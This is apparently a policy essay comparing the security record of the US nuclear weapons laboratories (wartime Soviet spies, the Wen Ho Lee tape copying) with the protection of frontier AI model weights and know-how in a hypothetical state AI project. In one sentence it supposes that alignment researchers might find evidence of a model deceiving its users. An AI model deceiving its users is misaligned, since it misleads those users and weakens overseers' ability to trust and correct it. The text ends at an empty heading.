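# What the record of US national laboratories implies for a government-run frontier AI project

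## What a national laboratory is and what a state AI project would have to protect

The US national laboratories are research centres owned by the federal government. Outside organisations run all but one of them. The Department of Energy (DOE) has seventeen. Los Alamos (founded in 1943), Lawrence Livermore (1952) and Sandia design and engineer the country's nuclear weapons. These three weapons laboratories have spent decades guarding some of the most dangerous technical knowledge in the world, with mixed results.

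The record of the US national laboratories bears on a newer idea, that the government should build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems itself or take control of the companies that do. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the wartime atomic bomb project to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) starts from that recommendation. A state AI project, meaning a frontier AI effort that a government owns or directly controls, remains hypothetical in the United States. Anyone who set one up would have to keep foreign states from stealing the models, and would also need researchers who could find out whether the models are safe and be listened to when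 the models are not.

### Who owns, who runs, who inspects

The laboratories' arrangement is usually called "government-owned, contractor-operated". The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and sets the mission. The operating contractor, which is a university, a company or a consortium, employs the scientists and runs the laboratory from day to day under a management and operating contract. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the arrangement comes from the Manhattan Project, which needed to recruit the best scientists quickly, and Congress continued it in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

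The University of California ran Los Alamos from the start. It is still a member of Triad National Security, the consortium that now runs the laboratory, along with Battelle and Texas A&M University, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026). The university also belongs to the consortium that runs Livermore, with Bechtel and two other companies. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia.

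Under these contracts, the government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee, which is either fixed or depends on a yearly evaluation. The contracts usually run for five years, with options up to ten. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, puts spending on such contracts across the eight nuclear weapons sites at about $18 billion in fiscal year 2023. GAO had also found that few contractors can do this work and that the contracts come up for competition less often than other federal ones. The government can therefore seldom use its heaviest sanction, which is to give the site to another contractor.

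A Los Alamos physicist who studies how plutonium ages works for Triad, and so do the managers above, up to and including the laboratory director. The first federal employees in the chain work in a field office at the site (called a site office in older documents), where they manage the contract and oversee safety and security. Most direction of the weapons work comes from programme offices at the headquarters of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created inside DOE in 1999, partly out of concern about security.

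The NNSA Administrator is also an under secretary of DOE and works with the Secretary of Energy, but the law limits the authority that the Secretary and the rest of the department have over NNSA. Congress has final oversight. The Senate confirms the Secretary and the Administrator, and Congress passes one act each year to authorise the weapons programmes and another to fund them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024).

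In fiscal year 2022, GAO counted about 1,800 federal employees at NNSA and about 59,000 contractor staff at its sites, or some 33 for each federal employee. Congress caps the number of federal employees. With so few, officials cannot follow much of the technical work first-hand and have to rely on what the contractor tells them. If a physicist thinks something is wrong with a warhead, the concern ordinarily goes to Washington through managers whose employer earns a fee for good performance.

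### Clearances, Restricted Data and compartmentation

A person needs both a security clearance and a need-to-know to see a nuclear secret. A clearance is a finding, made after a background investigation, that the person is eligible for a given kind of secret. DOE has five types, according to the Department of Energy (2020) manual for its headquarters; the best known is the Q clearance. DOE must decide that a job requires a clearance before anyone can apply for one. Need-to-know means that the person's work requires that particular information. Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process* states that neither rank nor a clearance is enough alone.

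Compartmentation applies the need-to-know rule to a whole organisation. Managers divide the work so that each person learns only what their task requires, and a spy in one part can steal only that part's secrets. But colleagues cannot check or learn from work they are not allowed to see.

Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear secrets. It covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except information the government has declassified or removed from the category. Because the statute applies to "all data", lawyers call such information "born classified". According to the encyclopedia entry *Restricted Data*, this reading makes the information secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if that person never worked for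 the government.

### What there is to protect

Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training, stored as files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, treats them as the thing most worth guarding because they are the product of the expensive computing, data and engineering that went into the model. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of the computing at under half a cent for about 750 words.

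A state project would also have to protect its know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), treats the techniques behind AI progress as harder to guard than weights, because they are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Some of the most valuable techniques can be explained in a few sentences. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing a language model needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months because of better methods, so a rival who gets the methods also benefits on every later model.

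Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as intended and to check whether they do, needs a different kind of protection. The researchers have to run a model, retrain it and study its internal workings, so they need access that a security officer would want to restrict. They may also find something that could delay the whole project, such as evidence that a model deceives its users, and a manager with a deadline would have reason to limit who is cleared to see it.

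### The five security levels

RAND defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each should stop. The table lists each level and RAND's estimate of what a single operation by that class of attacker involves, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Level | Attacker | Scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
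| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
| SL4 | Leading state services on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing |
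| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

An employee with a grudge falls under SL3, but one whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited belongs under SL4 or SL5, because RAND counts human intelligence work among the skills of attackers at those levels.

The definitions of the higher levels are worded more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations in its class. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and a catalogue of known attacks, and the experts disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop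 any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore best read as a target set by informed people, since nobody has yet shown by trial that it would work.

### Forms a state AI project could take

The most direct form of state AI project is a federal agency whose own civil servants build the models. Most federal laboratories work this way, according to Jefferson Lab, though only one of DOE's does. The line of command is short, but pay is the obvious obstacle. According to figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for nearly all government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more.

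Much of the appeal of a contractor-run laboratory is that it avoids federal pay rules. The Federation of American Scientists proposes one under the Department of Commerce that would measure and evaluate AI models and leave industry to build frontier models. Even this smaller project would take time, since recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to go from announcement to operation. The proposal also cites a complaint from DOE's laboratories that closer supervision after earlier management problems led to micromanagement.

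In a consortium, several AI companies would pool staff, computing and models in a joint body that the government funds and directs. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, is a precedent for the legal form but a weak one for the incentives. AI companies would be showing their best methods to their closest rivals, while Triad members such as the University of California and Battelle do not compete to sell the weapons the laboratory designs.

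The government could also leave the companies in place and control them closely by dictating their security measures, vetting their staff, restricting their customers and deciding which models they may train. Some writers call this soft nationalisation. It would be the least disruptive option and could start the soonest. But it overlaps with ordinary regulation, and the label "state AI project" fits only once officials can decide what a company trains and who may access the weights.

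Supporters of a state project argue that if the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, a company is poorly equipped to stop it, while the government has counter-intelligence, vetting powers and guarded sites that no company can buy. A state project could also keep a model off the market while researchers tested it, which is hard for a firm with investors and competitors. Some supporters add that elected officials should make decisions this important.

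Chessen and Martell argue against a secret, militarised and centralised project, warning that it would put too much power in few hands and lose the public's trust, as nuclear energy did. They also expect it to provoke a race with China in building power stations and data centres, where China is strong. They would rather copy the Apollo moon programme, which was public and civilian. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took some 0.4 per cent of national output a year, or $100 billion today, so Chessen and Martell object more to secrecy and centralisation than to government spending. They also want the most expensive models protected from theft, but they do not explain how an open programme would do that.

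Opponents can also point to how the government manages what it already owns. GAO has listed DOE's contract and project management as high-risk since 1990. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports the auditors' latest figures, which show that overruns on major projects rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion and delays from 9 years to 30. Part of this comes from the difficulty of building plutonium and uranium plants. A data centre is a more ordinary building, so the worry about supervising contractors applies more readily to an AI project than the worry about construction.

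### How weights differ from bomb secrets

Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making those takes reactors or enrichment plants that are expensive and hard to hide. During the Cold War the United States produced 1,045 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 103.4 tonnes of plutonium, and by the end of the 1980s more than 115,000 people worked at the 14 main weapons facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A small arsenal needs far less material, since a single bomb takes kilograms, but it still needs a reactor or enrichment plant. Model weights have no comparable barrier, because a thief can copy the whole file and run the model at once on enough suitable chips, which many companies and governments already own and others can rent.

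Weights also differ from warheads in how they are used. A warhead deters while it sits in a bunker, and its drawings can stay in a vault for years, but weights are useful only while they are loaded on machines and running. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, public service over the internet, and use on a customer's premises. A state project could give up the last two but hardly the first three, which include alignment research.

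RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Engineers can partly resolve this by building an interface that gives users the model's answers but not its weights, since most users need only the answers.

The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or stop than the loss of a bomb's key facts, which someone can carry out in their memory. AI know-how can leave that way too, and a thief who has only the know-how still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. In both respects, know-how is much more like a bomb design than the weights are, so the old habits of nuclear secrecy probably suit know-how better than they suit weights.

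Bomb designs and model weights also age differently. A bomb design from the 1940s would still work. Stolen weights lose their commercial edge when a better model appears, but years later they can still help an attacker in all the ways they could on the day of the theft.

The last difference is where the experts work. After 1945 the government held a legal monopoly on producing bomb material, and a physicist who wanted to design weapons could do so only for the government. The people who know how to train frontier models work for private companies, change employers, and mostly have never held a clearance. No equivalent of Restricted Data covers what they know. Chessen and Martell think it is already too late to restrict that knowledge, given how far it has spread since 2017. That is plausible for the general methods, which researchers published, but less so for the weights of a model that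 nobody has trained yet.

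## Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos

The Army intended Los Alamos to be the most secret site of the Manhattan Project. At least four people who worked there during the war passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and a fifth did so from two other project sites. Nobody caught any of them before the war ended.

### The wartime security regime

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, wanted the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, did not much mind, but many of the physicists he hoped to recruit objected, and Groves backed down. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer wanted his staff to talk freely inside the laboratory and accepted that this meant tight controls at its perimeter.

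A fence more than nine feet high, with alarms and floodlights, surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole town. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the vicinity only in an emergency. After that they could make trips nearby, though not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and Army agents watched the surrounding towns. Inside the fences, people were careless with documents, and night patrols collected about thirty a week that had been left unlocked.

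Mail censorship began only in December 1943, about eight months after the laboratory opened. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mail Censorship* (2018) describes how residents handed in their letters unsealed and censors checked them for forbidden subjects, such as colleagues' names and the number of people at the site. The physicist Richard Feynman and his wife wrote to each other in code for fun, and the censors allowed this as long as she enclosed a key. Checking the mail could do little to stop someone from carrying notes out in person.

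Everyone needed a clearance, but Groves weighed each person's risk against what they could contribute, because his first priority was finishing the bomb quickly. The clearest example was Oppenheimer, whose wife and brother had been Communists. In June 1943 an Army counter-intelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer cleared the next month, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, and later wrote that no agency responsible only for security would have done so.

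Groves enforced strict compartmentation across most of the project. Officials even gave workers at one uranium plant a false account of what they were making. Historian Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes Oppenheimer's policy of June 1943 as a middle way between compartmentation and the free exchange most scientists wanted. At Los Alamos, people could read a secret document if it would help them work better or keep secrets better, and no rule governed conversation. Oppenheimer also started a weekly colloquium where scientists heard about each other's technical problems.

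Groves thought the colloquium revealed too much, while Oppenheimer argued that it kept up morale. They agreed to admit scientific staff but not technicians. Groves still banned any talk of the other sites' production schedules, although Los Alamos needed them to plan its own work.

### Five spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and refugee in Britain, came to Los Alamos with the British mission. He worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives, and gave the Soviets detailed notes on it. The Americans relied on Britain to vet him. According to the BBC correspondent Paul Reynolds, released files of MI5, the British security service, show that it repeatedly failed to investigate Fuchs properly, despite word from Germany that he had been a Communist. The Independent, citing released files, reports that he was an active agent by 1941, well before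 he reached Los Alamos.

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs when, in the project later known as Venona, they deciphered Soviet cables from the 1940s and found a report he had written, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Investigators still had no evidence they could use in court. His conviction in 1950 rested entirely on his confession, according to the catalogue of The National Archives in London.

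Fuchs's arrest led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, who led it to David Greenglass. The Army had cleared Greenglass, one of its machinists, and posted him to Los Alamos. He used the network of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, to pass on sketches of the moulds for the explosive charges used in implosion.

Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at the laboratory, which cleared him like any other recruit. He volunteered to spy for the Soviets. In October 1944, around his nineteenth birthday, he travelled to New York, where he and a friend went looking for a Soviet agent, according to The Nation. The friend then became his courier. Hall's information on implosion gave the Soviets a second source for checking what Fuchs told them. Codebreakers identified Hall too, but he did not confess when the FBI questioned him in 1951. The FBI let him go because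 a prosecution would have revealed Venona, according to Pruitt.

The public did not learn of the fourth Los Alamos spy until 2019, when Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* identified him from FBI files as Oscar Seborer, an Army technician. An informant inside the American Communist Party had heard about him in 1954 and 1955, after Seborer had defected. A family associate claimed that Seborer had handed over the "formula" for the bomb, but that is hearsay, and nobody has established what he gave away.

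George Koval, an American from Iowa, spied for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, but never worked at Los Alamos. The Army made him a health physics officer, responsible for radiation safety, first at the Oak Ridge uranium plants in Tennessee and then at Dayton, Ohio. Dayton produced polonium for the initiator, the part that starts the bomb's chain reaction. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Koval held a top-secret clearance and sent the Soviets detailed reports on the polonium work. The nuclear historian Robert Norris, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, calls his posting "just a lucky hit for the GRU". Koval returned to the Soviet Union in 1948, and the public learned of him only when Russia honoured him in 2007.

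| Spy | Began passing secrets | Identified | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941, in Britain | 1949–50 | About eight years |
| Hall | October 1944 | 1949, by codebreakers | About five years |
| Greenglass | Winter of 1944–45 | June 1950 | More than five years |
| Seborer | Between 1944 and 1946 | 1955 | About ten years |
| Koval | Autumn 1944 | After he left in 1948 | At least four years |

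Project security had some success. During the war, investigators broke up Soviet spying at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, and the suspects lost their jobs. In both places, the information went to Soviet consulates, whose staff the authorities were watching. Fuchs and Greenglass instead passed information to Gold, an inconspicuous courier. As Restricted Data: The Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out, this meant that the scientists and the Soviet officials, both under watch, never had to meet.

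AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* uses wartime Los Alamos as a starting point for thinking about a national AI project. It says staff passed rigorous FBI checks, worked in separated groups and had no communication with the outside world, but it doesn't mention the spies. In fact, residents wrote letters and took leave, and scientists from different groups met every week. Hall found his Soviet contact while on leave. The checks, whoever ran them, cleared all five spies. A planner who copied the real Los Alamos would get much weaker security than the article suggests.

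### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, according to Norris in HistoryNet's *American Who Infiltrated the Manhattan Project for the Soviets Honored in Russia*. The stolen material was therefore useful, but the time it saved is much harder to estimate. The Federation of American Scientists puts it at "about two years, according to some estimates".

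Another way to estimate how much time the spies saved is to compare the date of the Soviet test with American forecasts. One 1946 forecast, cited in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, pointed to about 1951. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that it would take until at least 1952 and that 1970 would not surprise him. According to Houghton, the consensus in Washington was that 1953 was the earliest probable date. By these forecasts, the Soviets were two to four years early, or more. But the forecasters could have misjudged Soviet industry as well as been unaware of the spying, so the whole gap cannot be credited to the spies.

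The way Soviet scientists used the material also complicates the estimate. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues that he had American secrets. According to the historian David Holloway, whose work the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarises, Kurchatov instead suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, which his physicists then investigated independently. They avoided some wrong turns but still had to do much of the work. The Soviet leadership was also in no hurry for most of the war, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, doubted his own spies' reports.

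Uranium was a separate constraint on the Soviet bomb project. A New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book describes how the Soviets obtained it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and mined it in Central Asia with prison labour. If uranium supply set the date of the first test, a finished design would have saved less time than it seems.

Some of the testimony is also unreliable. KGB officers' memoirs in the early 1990s described an atomic spy called Perseus, who Klehr and Haynes think was invented to protect Hall. According to Cold War Patriots' *George Koval, Russian Spy* (2019), Vladimir Putin said that Koval's work had sped up the Soviet bomb considerably, but Holloway found no trace of Koval's reports in seven volumes of Soviet project documents. Two years is a fair middle guess for how much spying sped up the Soviet bomb, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

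Kurchatov's physicists had to repeat experiments to check the spies' reports, whereas someone who stole model weights could test them just by running them.

### Compartments against open meetings

Some people conclude from this history that Los Alamos was too open. Anyone who regularly attended the colloquium could follow the whole laboratory's progress, and Fuchs and Hall were both entitled to attend. The differences in how much damage the spies did partly support this view. Greenglass could not attend because he was a technician, and he had only fragments to pass on, while Los Alamos National Laboratory judges that Fuchs did by far the most damage of its wartime spies.

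Fuchs worked on implosion himself, so even the strictest need-to-know rule would have given him the secret that mattered most. Koval is an even better test of compartmentalization, because he worked at Oak Ridge, where Groves's rules applied in full. Most of his fellow workers knew only their own site's activity, and often not what it made. But Koval's job checking buildings for radiation took him all over Oak Ridge, and a CIA journal's review of a book about him, CIA (2021), describes him driving an Army jeep across it daily. Compartments do not much constrain people who must check every building for radiation or administer every server in a data centre.

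The opposite lesson is that open discussion got the bomb built in time. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because nobody could put together the facts showing that enough uranium-235 for a bomb could be produced. Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics, and his figure is a guess about uranium production, most of which did not involve Los Alamos. Edward Condon, a senior physicist, left the laboratory after about a month, complaining that the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back".

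The laboratory's routine work gives firmer evidence of how secrecy and openness affected research. In 1943 its governing board warned that it could not schedule research sensibly without knowing when uranium and plutonium would arrive. Secrecy between sites caused delays. Inside Los Alamos, open discussion let people with different training work on the same problem. Its nuclear physicists knew little about how materials flow under an explosion, and the British consultant Geoffrey Taylor taught them much of what implosion required. Taylor and Fuchs both belonged to the British scientific contingent, so a rule against foreigners would have excluded both.

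Groves argued that compartments made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work. James Franck, a physicist on the project, accepted in 1945 that the Army had needed strict secrecy but said it had wasted talent and time. Szilard's estimate that compartments lost the project eighteen months and the estimate that spying saved the Soviets two years are both rough guesses, because neither can be tested. They are also too close to show whether secrecy or openness did more harm. The case for holding the colloquium is still stronger. Closing it would have reduced what Hall could learn, but Fuchs and Koval would still have had most of what they gave away. Scientists got most of their technical information from group meetings, seminars, informal talk and written reports, so closing the colloquium would mainly have weakened their sense of common effort.

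### Staff who object to the project

Hall said in 1997 that he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. A state AI project would give its staff a similar reason to object, since it would concentrate a powerful technology in one government's hands. Hall also approached the Soviets only after months at Los Alamos, and a background check at hiring cannot detect a decision the person has not yet made.

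Nationality would have been a poor guide to who was a spy, since Fuchs was the only foreigner among the five atomic spies. This matters for a government-run AI project because nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and it might be impossible to get security clearances for many of them, according to AI Frontiers.

Political opinions were not a much better warning sign. In 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed petitions it thought too radical. Vannevar Bush, who then oversaw atomic research, overruled it, arguing that scientists who might be security risks were safer inside the project, under oath and observation. Compton went on to run the Chicago laboratory. Communist ties were of some use as a warning, as Fuchs shows, but Oppenheimer had them too, and excluding him would have left the project without its director.

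The people who objected openly were not the ones who spied. Szilard and Condon attacked the secrecy rules. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a consultant at Los Alamos, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to share atomic information with other countries but failed to persuade them. Hall held a similar view but kept quiet about it. A security office that treated open dissent as a sign of disloyalty would have spent its time on Szilard and Bohr, and would have taught people like Hall to say even less. No one can know whether a fair hearing would have kept Hall from going to the Soviets, and Bohr's experience suggests that a hearing alone might not have satisfied Hall.

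## Wen Ho Lee and the weapons codes copied to tape

Between 1993 and 1997, Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, copied much of the laboratory's software for designing nuclear weapons onto portable tapes. The software could run on a suitable computer, whereas the wartime spies had passed on notes, sketches and reports that Soviet scientists then had to check. This makes Lee's case the closest precedent in the laboratories' history for copying model weights, although nobody has shown that he gave the files to anyone.

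Lee was born in Taiwan, became an American citizen in 1974 and joined Los Alamos in 1978. He held a Q clearance and worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons. The main figures in the case come from *Statement for the Record*, which Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh (2000) gave to the Senate. Lee spent nearly 40 hours over 70 days copying the equivalent of 400,000 pages. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts in December 1999 and let him plead guilty to one nine months later. Seven of his ten tapes were still missing, and just before the plea he revealed that he had made copies, so the true number could have been 14 or more. He says he destroyed them.

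### What the files could do

Weapons designers test their ideas by simulating an explosion on a computer. The simulation program calculates how the chemical explosive burns, how neutrons move and how fusion starts. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Indictment* calls this program a source code. The program needs data files on how materials behave at extreme temperatures and pressures, and an input file describing one weapon's exact dimensions and materials. Prosecutors called the input files electronic blueprints.

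Each of these is of limited use without the others. Lee copied all of them for both stages of a thermonuclear weapon, along with data from past nuclear tests that designers use to check their simulations. He took one of the programs in a version that left out some of the physics but ran on an ordinary workstation. Paul Robinson, the president of Sandia, testified that Lee had put each program on the tape with the subroutines it needed directly after it, so that a user would need few further instructions. According to Reno and Freeh, only two secure computer systems in the world held the complete set before Lee made his tapes.

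A thief with the tapes would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and people who knew how to use the software. But the tapes would have saved a weapons programme much of the work of writing that software and collecting the data, much as stolen weights save a rival from having to train its own model.

### From the closed network to ten tapes

Los Alamos divided its computers into partitions. Only people with Q clearances could use the secure partition, where the weapons work took place. The open partition required no clearance, and outsiders could reach it from the internet. One file store served both, and by default it kept classified files away from the open machines.

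The barrier between the secure and open computers allowed some transfers, because scientists often ran unclassified calculations on the more powerful secure machines and then needed the results on the open side. A cleared user could mark a file as unclassified and move it across, and the rules made that same user responsible for checking that it held no secrets. Lee marked weapons files as unclassified and moved them across. He managed this only after hours of failed attempts, which prosecutors offered as evidence that he acted deliberately.

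In 1993 and 1994, X Division's scientists did not have tape drives and needed a computer specialist's help to make a tape there. Lee went to a colleague in another division, who had a drive and showed him how to use it. The colleague's computer could not reach the secure partition, but by then the files were on the open one. Lee made nine tapes this way. By 1997, Los Alamos allowed tape drives on secure machines and its computer staff had fitted one to Lee's, so he copied the latest design program directly to a tenth tape. At the time, he was the main suspect in an FBI espionage investigation.

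Every safeguard on this route relied on Lee to classify his own files honestly. Under a two-person rule, a second authorised person would have had to approve his transfers to the open partition. The rule would have prevented the tenth tape only if it had also covered the tape drive, and people tend to add such exits later for convenience.

The files stayed on the open network for up to six years. *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), from the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight, cites a newspaper's count of more than 300 foreign attacks on DOE's unclassified systems in nine months of 1997 and 1998. That count covers the whole department and does not show that anyone reached Lee's files.

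### The search for a different leak

The FBI was investigating Lee for much of this time, but over a different matter. In 1995 a Chinese national gave the CIA a large cache of papers, including a 74-page Chinese document dated 1988. The document contained secret details of several American warheads, among them the W88, a compact warhead carried on Trident submarine missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the man, for reasons that remain unclear, but American analysts agreed that the secrets were real.

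DOE scientists were already worried about how quickly Chinese warheads were improving. The department opened an inquiry, which concluded in May 1996 that the W88 information had most likely leaked from Los Alamos. It named Lee and his wife Sylvia, who had also worked there, as "the most logical suspects", but warned that it had not ruled out others. The FBI took over the case and investigated hardly anyone else.

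The FBI had an older lead that pointed to Lee's computer. In 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist visited Los Alamos and greeted Lee warmly, though Lee had never reported knowing him. A source told the FBI that Lee had helped the Chinese with computer codes. Agents suspended that investigation in November 1995 to wait for DOE's inquiry, and when they resumed, they were looking for someone who had given away a warhead design in the 1980s. In 1998 they spent months investigating whether Lee was sending messages by satellite from his house, but they did not look at his files.

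The attorney general had a federal prosecutor, Randy Bellows, review the investigation. The Justice Department's *Final Report of the Attorney General's Review Team* (2000), usually called the Bellows review, found that the case had gone wrong "from its very first moments" and that DOE staff had materially misled the FBI at the start. It also described "years investigating the wrong crime" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2001).

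The Senate subcommittee blamed the FBI more, because DOE's inquiry had asked for further investigation and the FBI did not carry it out. Evidence supports blaming both agencies. One of DOE's scientific experts told the FBI in 1999 that he had disagreed with the technical findings, but the inquiry had not mentioned any dissent. Reno and Freeh, however, accepted that the FBI should have checked the conclusions itself. About 250 people a year had access to the W88 information.

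The FBI never traced the W88 leak to Lee, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the FBI widened its search in 1999 and had shifted it to the Defense Department and its contractors by late 2000.

By then the affair had become a political fight. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported in May 1999 that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. It said this gave China design information "on a par with our own". The Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky replied that most of the committee's claims about theft lacked support and that it had either overstated the damage or not described it. The committee's defenders answered that the proof was classified.

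The most careful assessment, by the intelligence agencies in April 1999, found that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's weapons programme. But the agencies could not tell whether China had obtained blueprints, and they saw no apparent modernisation of its deployed missiles. A presidential advisory board, whose report led to the reorganisation of the weapons laboratories' management, agreed with this assessment.

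### The chances to catch him

Los Alamos had software that looked for unusual activity on its network, and it flagged Lee's transfers in 1993. But it flagged about 180 users a week, which came to more than 9,000 alerts a year. DOE later explained that many scientists were moving data at the time because the laboratory was changing its computer systems. Nobody investigated Lee's alert or told counter-intelligence staff about it.

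An alert that common is weak evidence about any one person, but it would have been much stronger evidence about someone already under investigation. The Senate subcommittee suggested comparing the alerts with the short list of such people. The software flagged Lee again in 1997, while he was a suspect, but the FBI didn't learn of that until April 1999.

In November 1996 the FBI asked a DOE counter-intelligence official for access to Lee's computer. Lee had signed a form the year before allowing the laboratory to monitor his network use, but the official did not find it because it was not in Lee's security or personnel file. FBI lawyers therefore decided that agents needed a warrant. According to the subcommittee, a search of the monitoring records alone would have exposed the copying almost three years earlier.

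The FBI prepared a request under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents. In August 1997 Justice Department lawyers declined to send it to the court, saying it did not show that the Lees had passed on the W88 information and offered little evidence of current spying. Bellows concluded that the request had met the legal standard. Reno thought it had not, and she and Freeh called the dispute a good-faith disagreement. It is reasonable to side with Bellows, because the lawyers had demanded something close to proof of guilt, though nobody can know what the surveillance would have found.

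After the request was refused, Freeh told DOE's leaders twice in 1997 that the FBI no longer had a reason to keep Lee in his job and that they could remove him. Lee kept his access for more than a year after the second warning. Leaving a suspect in place can help an investigation only if someone monitors him, and nobody was monitoring Lee's computer.

DOE finally acted in December 1998, when officials feared what the Cox Committee would report. A contractor gave Lee a polygraph test and said he had passed, and the FBI came close to dropping the case. FBI examiners later read the same charts as inconclusive at best. Lee has told investigators that the tapes were in his office on the day of the test. DOE suspended his access that afternoon, and he tried to get back in that evening and again at 3:30 the next morning. By 10 February he had made 18 attempts, according to Reno and Freeh.

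Nobody had warned the computer help desk about Lee, so it restored his account on the secure system when he asked. He then deleted more than 360 files from the open system. When he found that backup copies remained, the help desk explained how to delete those too. On 10 February 1999 he failed a second polygraph, given by the FBI, but agents waited another three weeks before searching his office, where they found a list of the files. Los Alamos dismissed him on 8 March.

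Bellows judged that the FBI had handled its first investigation of Lee well, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. That investigation began in 1982, after a wiretap recorded Lee calling a suspected spy. Even then, DOE's security office recommended taking away his access, but nobody did. An AI project could have all the right safeguards and still fail in the same way if the people who read the alerts, those who investigate staff and those who restore accounts do not talk to each other.

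### How dangerous the files were

Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance". Robinson mainly feared that they could help another country build very small warheads, which would be hard for missile defences to stop.

Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos and an expert for the defence, disputed the government's account. John Richter, a weapons scientist, testified for the defence that 99 per cent of the material was unclassified. He later told senators that he had meant only the programs, accepted that the input files contained important information, and called the loss "marginally harmful, at worst". The defence also pointed out that the files were at the Secret level, below Top Secret, and that staff could send such material by registered mail.

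When Lee copied the files, they carried a label for computer output so bulky that nobody could readily tell which parts were secret. DOE told prosecutors that the contents were Secret or Confidential Restricted Data, so the Congressional Research Service's description of the information as "not classified at the time" is too simple. Staff handled the files according to the label, and nobody had yet worked out exactly what was in them. An AI laboratory's stores of training records and partly trained models could easily end up in the same position.

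Reno and Freeh noted that the defence experts had not examined the tapes, and the Senate subcommittee found the government's witnesses more convincing. A technical expert who helped the FBI was more moderate, saying the files would not be enough to build or duplicate an American weapon but would save a foreign programme years of research and testing. His assessment fits the evidence better than what either side claimed in court.

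### Ethnicity and the choice of suspect

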